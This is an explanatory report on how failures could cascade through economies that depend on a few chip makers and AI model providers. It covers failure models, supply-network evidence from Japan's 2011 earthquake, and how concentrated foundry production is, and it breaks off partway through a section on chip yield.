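# Cascading failures in automated economies that depend on a few chip makers and AI model providers

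## What can fail, and what depends on it

In a cascading failure, the loss of one part of a system causes the loss of other parts that depend on it. The best-known cases are in power grids and banking systems. Automated economies face a similar problem because businesses are handing more of their work to AI, which runs on products that very few companies can supply. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, and a small group of firms run the large models that other businesses use to build their software. If one of these suppliers stops operating, ships a faulty product or comes under attack, the damage can reach companies that have never dealt with that supplier and may not know they rely on it.

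### From the lithography machine to the bank

A bank that uses AI to answer its customers' questions depends on several layers of suppliers. At the bottom are the makers of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme-ultraviolet light, and ASML in turn needs specialised parts and refined materials. The next layer up is the foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. A foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC needs ASML's machines for its advanced nodes, the newest generations of manufacturing process. Chip manufacturing also involves more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to an OECD count cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

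Packaging then joins the finished processor to stacks of very fast memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. A shortage of either component leaves the other idle. The result is an accelerator, a chip for the calculations that AI models need. Nvidia, the largest seller, designs its accelerators and relies on the foundry and the packaging plant to produce them. A data centre houses thousands of accelerators and needs a steady supply of them to grow, and it needs constant electricity to run. A model provider runs a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model on which others build many different applications) and sells access to it. The provider needs the data centre both to train the model and to answer each request. The application turns the model into a tool for one job and needs the provider to respond whenever somebody uses it. The business that uses such a tool is at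 the top, whether it is the bank or a freight firm whose planners route lorries.

Public documents identify some of the companies in this chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 web documents. The resulting dataset includes BNP Paribas, which in May 2026 extended a multi-year partnership with the French model provider Mistral AI that covers the deployment of generative AI in the bank. It also lists BNP Paribas as supporting an $830 million debt financing for a Mistral data centre, and ASML as buying about 11 percent of Mistral for €1.3 billion. Trouble at Mistral could therefore affect BNP Paribas as both a customer and a financier, and ASML, at the bottom of the chain, holds a stake in a company near the top.

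The dataset deserves some caution. Cen and colleagues checked 50 random entries by hand and found that 45 were right on all five fields, one had the wrong status and four had sources they could no longer check. A larger limit is that the search started from 36 model providers, so coverage is thinner for companies and people further from them, such as chip makers and ordinary users. A documented partnership also doesn't show how much of a bank's work would stop without it.

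### Three terms for how things fail

A single point of failure is a part whose loss stops the whole system because nothing can replace it in time, such as the only bridge to an island with no ferry. In a common-cause failure, several parts fail together because they share a fault or a supplier, not because one brings down the next. For example, two alarm clocks plugged into the same socket both go dark in a power cut. Contagion is failure passing from one part to another along a link between them, as when a late train delays its connecting train, which then delays the one after that.

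A single event can involve cascading failure, common-cause failure and contagion. Suppose a model provider goes down and forty banks lose the software that checks their payments. The failure cascades from the provider to the banks, and it is a common-cause failure among the banks because the same outage affects them all. Contagion begins if one of them then misses a payment and the bank that was owed the money cannot pay its own creditors. These failures need different remedies. A cap on what banks may owe one another would slow the contagion, but it would do nothing for the forty banks that lost their software.

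Financial definitions of systemic risk tend to emphasise contagion. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces how the concept developed and quotes the legal scholar Schwarcz, who considers its essential feature to be an event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. This describes a run of bank failures well but fits simultaneous losses rather badly, because they don't happen in sequence.

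When many users rely on the same or very similar technology, a condition known as monoculture, failures are likely to affect them simultaneously. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applies this point to agents, AI systems that take actions through software tools as well as producing text. If current trends continue, a few similar models will power many agents, which will then share failure modes, security holes and biases. *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, lists reliance on a few hardware and cloud suppliers separately from the widespread use of similar models and training data. This distinction is useful because similar models can lead many firms to make the same mistake even when every supplier is working normally.

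### Why market share is not enough

Whether a supplier is a single point of failure depends on substitutability, which is how far, and how quickly, another supplier or input can do the same job. A large market share is not enough by itself. If a bakery that sells 80 percent of a town's bread closes, but shops in the next town can send vans by the following morning, the town is short of bread for one breakfast. A laboratory that makes the only drug for one patient in a thousand has a tiny share of the medicines market, but its closure would be catastrophic for those patients.

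Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures market concentration at each layer of the AI industry with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all market shares, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Use of the most capable models scores about 1,150, equivalent to between eight and nine firms of equal size, and cloud computing scores 1,410. Both are below 1,800, the level above which US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated. ASML's machines score the maximum of 10,000. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described the market for general-purpose AI as highly concentrated among a few players, so the two sources disagree about the model layer.

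Part of the disagreement may come from what Akimitsu counts. The model figure is based on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many competing models in one place, and its customers can presumably switch most easily. A bank that has built its tests, contracts and internal approvals around one model could take far longer to switch, regardless of the index. Akimitsu argues more generally that a concentration figure is informative when the market boundary lies where substitution is hard, and misleading when the boundary is too wide.

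Counting business links has a similar weakness. TSMC is not among the fifteen best-connected organisations that Cen and colleagues list, where Google comes first with 1,345 links, but it ranks highest on their measure of how far upstream a supplier stands. This is partly because their search began with model providers, but a foundry with a few very large customers would look poorly connected in any such count.

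### Four quantities

How much harm a failure does depends on four quantities:

- the number of users who share the supplier;
- substitutability, which for a given user comes down largely to the time it takes to switch;
- the time the supplier needs to recover;
- the stock or spare capacity that users hold, expressed as the time for which it keeps them going.

For a single user the last three combine in simple arithmetic. The user must wait until the supplier recovers or a replacement is ready, whichever comes first, and the stock covers the beginning of the wait. If *R* is the recovery time, *W* the time to switch and *S* the time that stocks last, the interruption is

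*D* = max(0, min(*R*, *W*) − *S*).

Customers need different protection against foundry failures and model provider failures. In an invented example, a foundry needs twelve months to recover, and its customer holds three months of finished chips. Moving the chip design elsewhere would take twenty-four months, so the customer waits and goes nine months without chips. Doubling the stock would cut that to six months. In the same example, a model provider is down for six hours, and its customer has no stock to draw on because answers cannot be stored before the questions are asked. A backup that takes an hour to connect would cut the outage to one hour, so this customer needs a rehearsed failover, the switch to a backup when the first supplier fails.

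Multiplying *D* by the number of users misstates the total damage, because the number of users changes *W*. Suppose 100,000 firms share a provider and all of them have named the same rival as their backup. If the provider fails and the rival has room for only 10,000 more customers, nine in ten of those firms cannot switch, though any one of them could have switched easily if it alone had lost service. Substitutability is therefore partly a property of the whole market, and a firm that tests its failover alone will overestimate it.

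Evidence from outside AI suggests that substitutability matters a great deal. Akimitsu cites work by Barrot and Sauvagnat on natural disasters that struck suppliers, which found that customers suffered large losses, concentrated where the input was specific and hard to replace. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, also names substitutability, along with criticality and concentration, as a vulnerability that arises when financial firms rely on a few AI suppliers (FSB 2025). The arithmetic above omits criticality, in the ordinary sense of how badly the user needs the input, so it gives an hour without a drafting assistant the same *D* as an hour without payment checks, even though the resulting harm is very different.

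### Stopped supply, stopped service and wrong answers

Supply stops when new goods no longer arrive: machines at the foundry, or accelerators at the data centre. Everything already installed keeps running, so the harm begins slowly and builds as stocks run down, equipment wears out and demand grows. Price gives a poor warning of it. Akimitsu shows why with a standard result from the theory of costs, in which the percentage change in a product's cost, for a one percent rise in the price of an input, equals that input's share of the cost:

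∂ln *C* / ∂ln *p* = θ.

Here *C* is the unit cost of the product, *p* the price of the input and θ the input's cost share. Gallium, a metal that some chips require, has a very small θ. If it made up a thousandth of a chip's cost (again an invented figure), doubling its price would raise that cost by about a tenth of a percent. If no gallium arrived and nothing could replace it, the factory could not make the chip at any price. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium. It began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

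Service stops when a data centre or model provider goes offline. The harm starts within seconds and everyone can see it, so users at least know to look for a replacement. The useful reserve here is spare capacity, such as a contract with a second provider or employees who still know how to do the work by hand.

A service can also keep running but produce wrong results. A model may give bad answers after a faulty update, or a chip may return a wrong result without signalling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Failover does not start, because the supplier passes every automatic check. Recovery time then includes the time it takes somebody to notice the problem, and users still have to find and undo the decisions they made using the wrong results. A second supplier helps only if its errors differ from those of the first and somebody compares their outputs.

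### Shared models and the four levels of systemic risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment of the science by more than a hundred experts, discusses single points of failure mainly in terms of shared models. A small number of models, most of them from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. A fault or vulnerability in one model can therefore affect every application that uses it and cause harm in several sectors at once. Models that look independent may also share weaknesses, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. Developers and regulators struggle to see which applications depend on a given model, and fixing a model after release disrupts the businesses that use it.

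The report describes what can happen but gives no probabilities. The 2025 edition said that little research existed on predicting or mitigating such failures. Under the stricter definition above, a widely shared model is always a possible common cause of failure, but it is a single point of failure only for users who cannot replace it in time. Similarity between models matters here because a backup cannot serve as a replacement if it shares the weakness that caused the failure.

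Hacker and colleagues sort the risks by where AI meets the rest of society, and they propose four levels:

| Level | What goes wrong | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many sectors adopt one model or platform and inherit its faults | Biased outputs from a leading language model spread through hiring, lending and content moderation |
| Multi-model | Several models fail in the same way or at the same time | Institutions whose models learned from similar data trade alike and amplify market swings |
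| Model and platform | A large platform spreads or reinforces what the model produces | The model Grok generated intimate images of people without their consent, at scale, on the social network X |
| Model and institution | AI becomes part of government, policing or finance and creates structural weaknesses | Predictive policing carries past bias into decisions about where officers go |

The levels reflect a disagreement about what makes a risk systemic. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that define its systemic-risk category if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues object that this test could miss a small model capable of wide damage because it sits deep inside critical infrastructure, and could include a huge model that few institutions depend on. The four quantities are consistent with this objection,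 since none of them measures how capable a model is.

The levels overlap, however. A dominant model used in the lending departments of most banks belongs to both the first and the fourth. Most of the examples also involve a service that keeps running but produces wrong results. The table has no level for hardware, so it leaves out a foundry that stops shipping, even though the models at every level run on chips.

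## How failures spread: four models

Recovery time, switching time and stocks determine how long one user goes without a supplier, but not how likely many users are to fail at once or how far a failure spreads beyond the first supplier. Engineers, physicists and economists have modeled different parts of that problem. The four models below cover shared causes, contagion, networks that depend on each other, and production. Each can be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more when applied to the wrong case.

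### Shared causes

A nuclear power station has several emergency pumps so that it can safely lose one. Multiplying the pumps' separate chances of failure gives a tiny chance of losing them all, but that answer is wrong if one maintenance crew can leave the same fault in every pump. The beta-factor model corrects for this with one extra number. Let *Q* be the chance that a given component fails, and β the share of its failures that come from a cause common to the whole group. Then

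chance that this component fails alone = (1 − β)*Q*,

chance that all components fail together = β*Q*.

According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1989 manual *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, this was the first model analysts applied to common-cause failures in practical risk studies.

Suppose each of ten firms has a 1 percent chance of losing its AI service in a given year, and 10 percent of those losses come from a cause that hits all ten. The chance that all ten lose service together is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. If the failures were independent, it would be 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. Adding an eleventh firm exposed to the same cause would make the probability under independence a hundred times smaller, but the probability with a shared cause would stay at 1 in 1,000.

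The result depends almost entirely on β. IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) treats 0.1 as a conservative general value for components with little failure data, and 0.2 as a reasonable worst case. Those values come from nuclear equipment such as pumps, valves and diesel generators, and may not apply to firms that rent the same AI model. If the provider's outages caused half of the firms' losses, β would be 0.5 and all ten firms would fail together about once in 200 years.

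Even with the right β, the model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause hits everyone or nobody. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission manual, it is reasonably accurate in some cases for up to three or four components, and generally too pessimistic beyond that. The figure of 1 in 1,000 for ten firms is therefore probably too high for the inputs given. Better data would help, but the IAEA guide notes that no records exist of very large numbers of components failing together.

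The beta factor model can also be too optimistic. Suppose each shared cause hits only two of the same ten firms. Each firm still has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a shared failure, so the group still averages 0.01 firm failures a year from shared causes. If all ten firms fail together, as the model assumes, that average means one event in 1,000 years, but if only two fail at a time, it means one in 200. If losing any two firms is enough to stop a payment system, the model understates the risk from shared causes fivefold.

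A more flexible version, the alpha-factor model, uses a separate number for the fraction of failures that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. The drawback, according to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), is that engineers usually know a lot about how often a component fails and very little about these fractions. Both versions also treat the components as interchangeable, so losing two small lenders counts the same as losing two payment processors. Lagos and Ávila (2026) point out in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* that two systems with the same number of failed components can have very different remaining lives, depending on which components failed.

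In work on software, *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines a common-cause failure by a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that lets the cause reach several components. In AI, a faulty model update is a cause, and sending it to every customer on the same day is a coupling mechanism. Breaking the coupling can help even when the fault remains. In the nuclear manual's example, a plant services three pumps one month apart and tests between services, so staff will probably find a mistake made on one pump before they repeat it on all three.

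### Errors that do not average out

Shared causes also limit how much a firm gains by consulting several models. Suppose a lender averages *N* models' estimates of a borrower's risk. Each model's error has variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors scatter), and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average combines *N* individual variances with *N*(*N* − 1) terms for the pairs:

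[*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* towards zero but leaves ρσ² unchanged, because that term doesn't contain *N*. With σ² = 100 and ρ = 0.3, the variance of the average is 100 for one model, 37 for ten and 30.7 for a hundred. However many models are added, the variance stays above 30, so they reduce it no further than 1/ρ (about 3.3) independent models would.

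The result then depends on ρ, which researchers have begun to measure for AI models. However, a low ρ isn't enough to make a group of models safe. If every model rates a certain kind of borrower ten points too high, that constant error adds nothing to the variance or the correlation, and averaging doesn't reduce it. The formula also describes ordinary variation, so two groups of models could have the same ρ in everyday use, but in a crisis the models in one group could make unrelated mistakes while those in the other all make the same mistake.

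### Contagion

Analysts keep cascades out of the beta-factor model on purpose. Under the nuclear manual's definition, the shared cause cannot be the failure of another component. If one bank's failure brings down its creditors, the number that matters is *M*, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One initial failure leads to *M* more, those lead to *M*², and the expected total is

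1 + *M* + *M*² + *M*³ + … = 1/(1 − *M*), if *M* is below 1.

At *M* = 0.5 the total is two failures, at 0.9 it is ten and at 0.99 it is a hundred. Above 1 the sum has no limit, and the expected number of failures grows until too few healthy firms are left to sustain the cascade. The same threshold separates a disease outbreak that fades from an epidemic. A change in *M* from 0.9 to 1.1 matters far more than an equal change from 0.2 to 0.4.

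In a network where firms connect at random, *M* depends on the number of links each firm has, *k*, and on the chance *t* that a failure passes along any one link:

*M* = *t* × (⟨*k*²⟩ − ⟨*k*⟩) / ⟨*k*⟩,

where the angle brackets mean an average over all firms. The square appears because a failure travelling along a link is more likely to arrive at a firm with many links, which can then pass it on to many others. Two networks with the same average number of links can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In these invented examples, *t* is 0.2:

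| Network | Average links per firm | *M* |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm has 4 links | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| 90 percent of firms have 2 links, 10 percent have 22 | 4.0 | 2.40 |
| The uneven network after losing 30 percent of its links at random | 2.8 | 1.68 |
| The uneven network after a cap of 10 links per firm | 2.8 | 0.77 |

The cap and the random cuts remove the same number of links, but only the cap stops the cascade from growing. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore start with the firms that have the most links.

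Cutting links can also make matters worse, because *t* may depend on how many links a firm has. For example, a bank with reserves equal to 10 percent of its loans survives one default if it lends equally to twenty borrowers, because it loses 5 percent of its loans. If a rule makes it lend the same total equally to only five borrowers, one default costs it 20 percent and it fails. The chance *t* can also rise during the cascade, as when customers of a failed model provider all move to a rival and overload it.

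*M* is an average, so a value above 1 doesn't make a large cascade certain. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, about 42 percent of cascades still die out by themselves. The formula also doesn't include how long each round of failures takes. At *M* = 2, the tenth round has about a thousand failures whether a round takes a week or a second, but people have a chance to intervene only in the slow case.

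### Two networks that need each other

Power stations need communication networks to control them, and communication networks need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this two-way dependence with two networks, A and B, that have the same number of nodes. Each node in A depends on one node in B, which depends on it in return. A node works only if it belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network and its partner works.

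The cascade begins when a random fraction of the nodes in A fails, causing their partners in B to fail too. Some surviving nodes in A are now cut off from the main cluster, so they and their partners also fail. Those losses cut off more nodes in B, which fail along with their partners in A. The process continues until no more nodes are cut off or the whole system has failed.

For networks with random links, the outcome comes from a short equation. Let *p* be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure, *k* the average number of links per node and *m* the fraction still working at the end. For one network alone,

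*m* = *p*(1 − *e*^(−*km*)),

and for two interdependent networks with the same *k*,

*m* = *p*(1 − *e*^(−*km*))².

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has a link to the working cluster. In the coupled system a node needs that link in both networks, so the chance is squared. If the working cluster is so small that a node has a 10 percent chance of a link to it in each network, the chance of a link in both is only 1 percent. Because a small cluster therefore cannot sustain itself, the system collapses abruptly from a sizeable working cluster to none.

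A single random network keeps a large working cluster as long as *p*, the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure, is above 1/*k*, where *k* is the average number of links per node. For two coupled networks, Buldyrev and colleagues put the limit at 2.4554/*k*. With four links per node, a single network's main cluster shrinks smoothly towards zero as the initial loss approaches 75 percent of nodes. The coupled pair can withstand an initial loss of only about 39 percent. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from 31 percent to practically zero.

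Cutting links inside these networks makes it easier for nodes to become disconnected from the core, whereas in contagion, cutting links between banks can stop failures from spreading. Highly connected hubs hold a single network together when nodes fail at random, but they no longer provide this protection in the coupled model. There, a hub may depend on a partner with only one or two links, and it stops working when that partner becomes isolated.

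A network can seem stable until shortly before it collapses. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) describes simulations with 128,000 nodes per network in which the initial damage was just past the level that causes collapse. The working cluster stayed nearly the same size through many rounds of failure, then suddenly vanished. The paper also reviews a version in which only some nodes depend on the other network, as when some servers have emergency power. Collapse was abrupt when 80 percent of nodes were dependent and gradual when only 10 percent were. Giving enough servers backup power can therefore make the whole system fail gradually, in addition to protecting those servers.

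Havlin and colleagues illustrate the theory with Italy's nationwide blackout of September 2003. They ran the model on Italian networks, assuming that each communication server depended on the nearest power station. In their maps of the run, one failed station shuts down four servers, which isolates three more servers and then further stations, until the blackout covers more than half of the system. The maps support the claim that such a cascade is possible in a network of that shape, but they are weak evidence about what happened that night.

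Real power grids also differ from the model. Electricity divides among all available lines according to their physical properties, so when one line trips, the others may overload even though every node is still connected. Voltage problems can also cause failures, as they did in the Iberian blackout of April 2025. On the other hand, a region cut off from the main grid can sometimes keep running on its own generators, whereas the model counts every node outside the main cluster as failed. A real grid may therefore fail sooner or later than the formula predicts, so operators can't use 39 percent as a safety margin.

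The model also requires each side to depend on the other over a similar timescale. A bank may stop within minutes of losing its AI provider, but the provider doesn't stop when it loses one bank. Power grids need new chips and foundries need electricity, but a power cut affects a foundry at once, while a grid could run for a long time on the chips it already has.

### Small inputs and large losses

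Economists usually estimate the importance of an industry from how much money people spend on its products. A result called Hulten's theorem justifies this for small shocks. If productivity in one industry changes slightly, the effect on total output is approximately

percentage change in GDP ≈ (industry's sales / GDP) × percentage change in its productivity.

If an industry with sales equal to 1 percent of GDP becomes 5 percent less productive, GDP therefore falls by about 0.05 percent. The industry's supply links affect this result only by adding to its sales.

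When an economy is made up of many small firms, unrelated shocks to them should largely cancel out. If 10,000 equal firms, each with sales of one ten-thousandth of GDP, suffer unrelated shocks of around 10 percent, GDP moves by only about 0.1 percent. *Economic Networks* (2022) concludes from a model without links between firms that either small shocks explain little of the economy's swings or something amplifies them. A dominant supplier is one possible amplifier. If one firm has sales worth 20 percent of GDP, a 10 percent shock to it moves GDP by 2 percent, however many small firms there are. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, credit Acemoglu and co-authors (2012), among others, with working out when shocks can pass along supply links and become large for the whole economy.

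Hulten's rule implies that losing some of an input that costs little, such as the gallium in a chip, has only a small effect on output. This can be badly wrong when much of the input disappears, and economists including Baqaee and Farhi (2019) have examined why. The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. At ε = 0 they must use inputs in fixed proportions, while at ε = 1 they can substitute enough that each input keeps a constant share of costs.

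A standard production formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) shows the effect. Let θ be the input's normal share of costs and *x* the fraction of its normal supply that arrives, with all other inputs unchanged. Output, as a fraction of its normal level, is

*Y* = [(1 − θ) + θ*x*ʳ]^(1/*r*), where *r* = (ε − 1)/ε,

or simply *x* raised to the power θ when ε is 1. Take an input worth 0.5 percent of costs and halve its supply. If ε is 0.1, *r* is −9, and one half to the power −9 is 512. Multiplying by 0.005 and adding 0.995 gives 3.555, and raising that to the power −1/9 gives 0.87. Output falls by 13 percent.

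| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if 5 percent of the input is missing | Output lost if half the input is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.026% | 0.35% |
| 0.5 | 0.026% | 0.50% |
| 0.2 | 0.028% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.033% | 13% |
| 0 (fixed recipe) | 5% | 50% |

The loss from a 5 percent shortage hardly changes between an elasticity of 1 and one of 0.1. At an elasticity of 0.1, however, a 50 percent shortage does about four hundred times the damage of a 5 percent one, so a firm or government judging by small shortages could easily conclude that the input was unimportant. Lowering the elasticity from 0.2 to 0.1 also multiplies the loss from a halved supply by seven, and few estimates for a specialised chip or chemical could be precise enough to show which row applies.

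Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, argue that even a very low elasticity doesn't describe a sudden stop well. In a standard model, prices rise at once, so the remaining supply goes to the buyers who value it most. In a real shortage, contracts hold prices down, deliveries to all buyers are late, and workers are idle while products sit unfinished. Their model therefore separates the short run from the long run. In their example, integrated circuits are a $500 billion market. A 5 percent loss of productivity costs about $25 billion in the long run, as Hulten's theorem predicts. In the short run, a 5 percent shortage of circuits stops 5 percent of the production of all goods that contain circuits or need them at some stage. Those goods are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is $250 billion.

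The $250 billion is an upper limit for that shortage, reached when every producer of the input is hit and its users have no alternative. Having several suppliers, or different technologies for making the same final product, reduces the loss. Once prices can adjust, chips go to their most valuable uses and the loss falls somewhere between the two figures. The calculation also leaves out stocks of finished goods. The argument fits a foundry that makes nearly all of a certain chip better than it fits a model provider with several close competitors.

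*Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) supports the same split with a different model, in which prices and quantities are slow to change and firms can go bankrupt. In this model, a stoppage in one industry can reduce GDP by far more than that industry's share of it, although Hulten's theorem holds again once prices and quantities have adjusted. The economist Larry Summers made the same point in a 2013 talk that Elliott and Jackson quote. He observed that electricity might be only 4 percent of the economy, but nobody who had lived through the loss of 80 percent of the electricity supply would believe a calculation that the economy had shrunk by only 3 percent.

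### Evidence from Japan's 2011 earthquake

The Great East Japan Earthquake gave economists a rare chance to measure how a disruption spreads through suppliers and customers. The earthquake, the tsunami and the nuclear accident at Fukushima did most of their damage in four prefectures that produced 4.6 percent of Japan's output. Growth there was 2.2 percentage points lower than in the previous year. Multiplying the two figures gives a direct loss of about 0.1 percentage points of national growth, but national growth fell by more than four times that amount.

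Carvalho and colleagues used a credit agency's records on roughly half of Japan's firms, including the names of each firm's suppliers and customers. They compared firms close to the disaster in the supply network with firms further away from it. The damage travelled in both directions:

| Link to a firm in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Its customers | 3.8 |
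| Its suppliers | 3.1 |
| Its customers' customers | 2.8 |
| Its suppliers' suppliers | 2.1 |

The effect on each firm weakened with distance from the damaged company, but it was still substantial two steps away, among partners of the company's direct partners. The combined national loss at each step didn't necessarily shrink at the same rate, because a firm usually has many more indirect partners than direct ones.

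The researchers estimated that national loss by fitting a production-network model to the data. In the model, the disaster reduced Japan's growth in the following year by 0.47 percentage points, but by only 0.21 points when they removed the links between firms inside the disaster area and firms outside it. By this estimate, those links accounted for more than half of the damage. The comparison between firms is direct evidence that disruption spread, while the national figures also depend on the model's assumptions. Supply links may also not explain all of the decline. Schnell and Weinstein (2012) attribute the long slump in industrial production to a lasting fall in energy output.

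The measured elasticities match the idea that substitution takes time. Carvalho and colleagues found that firms could, to some extent, replace one supplier's goods with another's over the year after the earthquake. Elliott and Jackson contrast this with Barrot and Sauvagnat's study of natural disasters, which found that, over a single quarter, a shortage of one input made the others less useful.

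## Where advanced chips are made, and why production is hard to move

Buyers of advanced chips would probably find it harder to replace a lost supplier than Japanese firms did after the 2011 earthquake. Only one to three companies can perform some production steps, and moving a design to another factory can take longer than repairing the original. However, chip plants in Taiwan and Japan restarted within days of four strong earthquakes between 2024 and 2026, so it would probably take a worse event to cause a long shutdown.

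### Suppliers at each step

To print one layer of a chip, a factory coats a wafer with a light-sensitive film, exposes the film through a patterned plate called a mask, and develops it like a photograph. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that expose the finest layers. Tokyo Electron makes most of the machines that coat and develop the wafer, and builds them in Kumamoto in southern Japan. In News On Japan's *Will Kumamoto Quake Drive Overseas Chipmakers Away?*, the semiconductor consultant Satoshi Oyama estimates that the company has more than 90 percent of the world market for these machines, and close to 100 percent for the most advanced processes. This is only one consultant's estimate, but it suggests that Tokyo Electron is nearly as dominant in these machines as ASML is in EUV.

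If either company stopped shipping, chip makers trying to expand would suffer first, and major ones are already waiting for deliveries. Oyama also doubts that equipment makers could easily spread production over several sites, because they rely on highly skilled technicians and networks of subcontractors.

TSMC dominates the next step, processing the wafers. It earned 72.5 percent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm TrendForce reported by ANI (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4 percent. TSMC's share was 64.4 percent in 2024 and 69.9 percent in 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share*, so the market has become more concentrated even as TSMC's rivals have introduced new processes.

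These figures cover all nodes, from AI processors to the simple chips in household appliances. People often say that Taiwan makes over 90 percent of advanced chips. One early source is the consulting firm BCG, which in 2021 placed 92 percent of the world's manufacturing capacity below 10 nanometres in Taiwan and the other 8 percent in South Korea. That result depended on the cutoff, which narrowly excluded Intel's most advanced process at the time because it was called "10-nanometre". Since 2021, TSMC has started making advanced chips in Arizona, Samsung has started shipping 2-nanometre products, and Intel has moved to newer processes.

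Revenue gives a rough idea of TSMC's current position in advanced chips. Nodes of 7 nanometres and below brought in 79 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026). At the same percentage, its second-quarter revenue of $40.2 billion would include about $32 billion from advanced chips. Samsung and SMIC together earned $6.3 billion from foundry work on all nodes. If all of that came from advanced chips, TSMC's share of the three companies' advanced-chip revenue would be about 84 percent. If only half of Samsung's foundry revenue and none of SMIC's came from advanced chips, TSMC's share would be about 95 percent.

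The true figure could be slightly below that range, because some of TSMC's revenue comes from packaging and other services. The estimate also leaves out the processors that Intel makes for itself and includes TSMC's output in Arizona, so it overstates how much of the world's advanced production is in Taiwan. It does support the narrower claim that, outside Intel's own products, most companies that need an advanced chip have TSMC make it.

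TSMC also packages chips. Its CoWoS method places a processor and stacks of memory side by side on a thin layer of dense wiring. Other companies offer rival methods, but a customer usually has to redesign the package to use them. A customer that buys masks, wafer processing and advanced packaging from TSMC could lose all three at once.

Many of these plants are also in the same part of Taiwan. TSMC (2025) lists packaging plants in Chiayi and Tainan, in southern Taiwan. According to a newspaper report cited in TrendForce's *7.0 Quake Hits* (2025), TSMC makes its 2-, 3- and 5-nanometre chips mainly in the Southern Taiwan Science Park and nearby Kaohsiung. A single earthquake in the south could therefore disrupt both chip production and packaging.

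Three companies make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, but their recent market shares are for all DRAM, the main working memory in computers. Samsung had 37.8 percent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix 28.7 percent and Micron 20.6 percent, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). Their shares of high-bandwidth memory alone may be quite different. Having three suppliers helps only if the other two can take more orders when one fails, and rising contract prices suggest that they have little spare capacity. The newest memory stacks also have a logic chip at the bottom. Samsung's foundry makes these chips for its own memory, so trouble at a foundry can hold up memory as well as processors.

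The makers of materials and gases are further up the supply chain. BCG counted more than 50 points in the chain where one region held over 65 percent of the world market. It found that many suppliers of silicon wafers, specialty chemicals and photoresist (the light-sensitive film) were in China and East Asia. A region's market share doesn't measure how many companies compete inside it. If ten firms in one region make the same chemical and a fire stops one plant, the other nine may be able to replace the lost output, but an earthquake or an export ban could stop all ten.

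### Why a design cannot simply move

A chip designer can't move production by sending the same file to another foundry, because a chip's layout has to suit the process that will make it. Each foundry sets design rules for each process, such as how narrow a wire may be and how close two wires may run. TSMC used 305 distinct process technologies in 2025 to make 12,682 products (TSMC, 2026). A layout that meets one foundry's rules will usually break another's, so engineers have to redo much of it and check again that the chip is fast enough and doesn't overheat. The new foundry then needs a new set of masks.

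Each attempt is slow because an advanced wafer spends months in the factory. In a hypothetical timetable, the redesign takes nine months, the masks one month, the first wafers four months, and testing and customer approval three months, so the customer has usable chips after 17 months. If testing reveals a fault, the engineers have to correct the design and replace the masks, and the next wafers take another four months to process. Extra money can pay for more engineers, but it can't shorten those four months by much.

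The foundry also has to learn to make the chip reliably. A standard formula for yield, the fraction of chips that work, is

*Y* = *e*^(−*DA*),

where *D* is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the chip in square centimetres. A phone processor covers roughly 1 square centimetre and a large AI processor about 8.

| Fatal defects per square centimetre | Phone processors that work | Large AI processors that work |
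|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |

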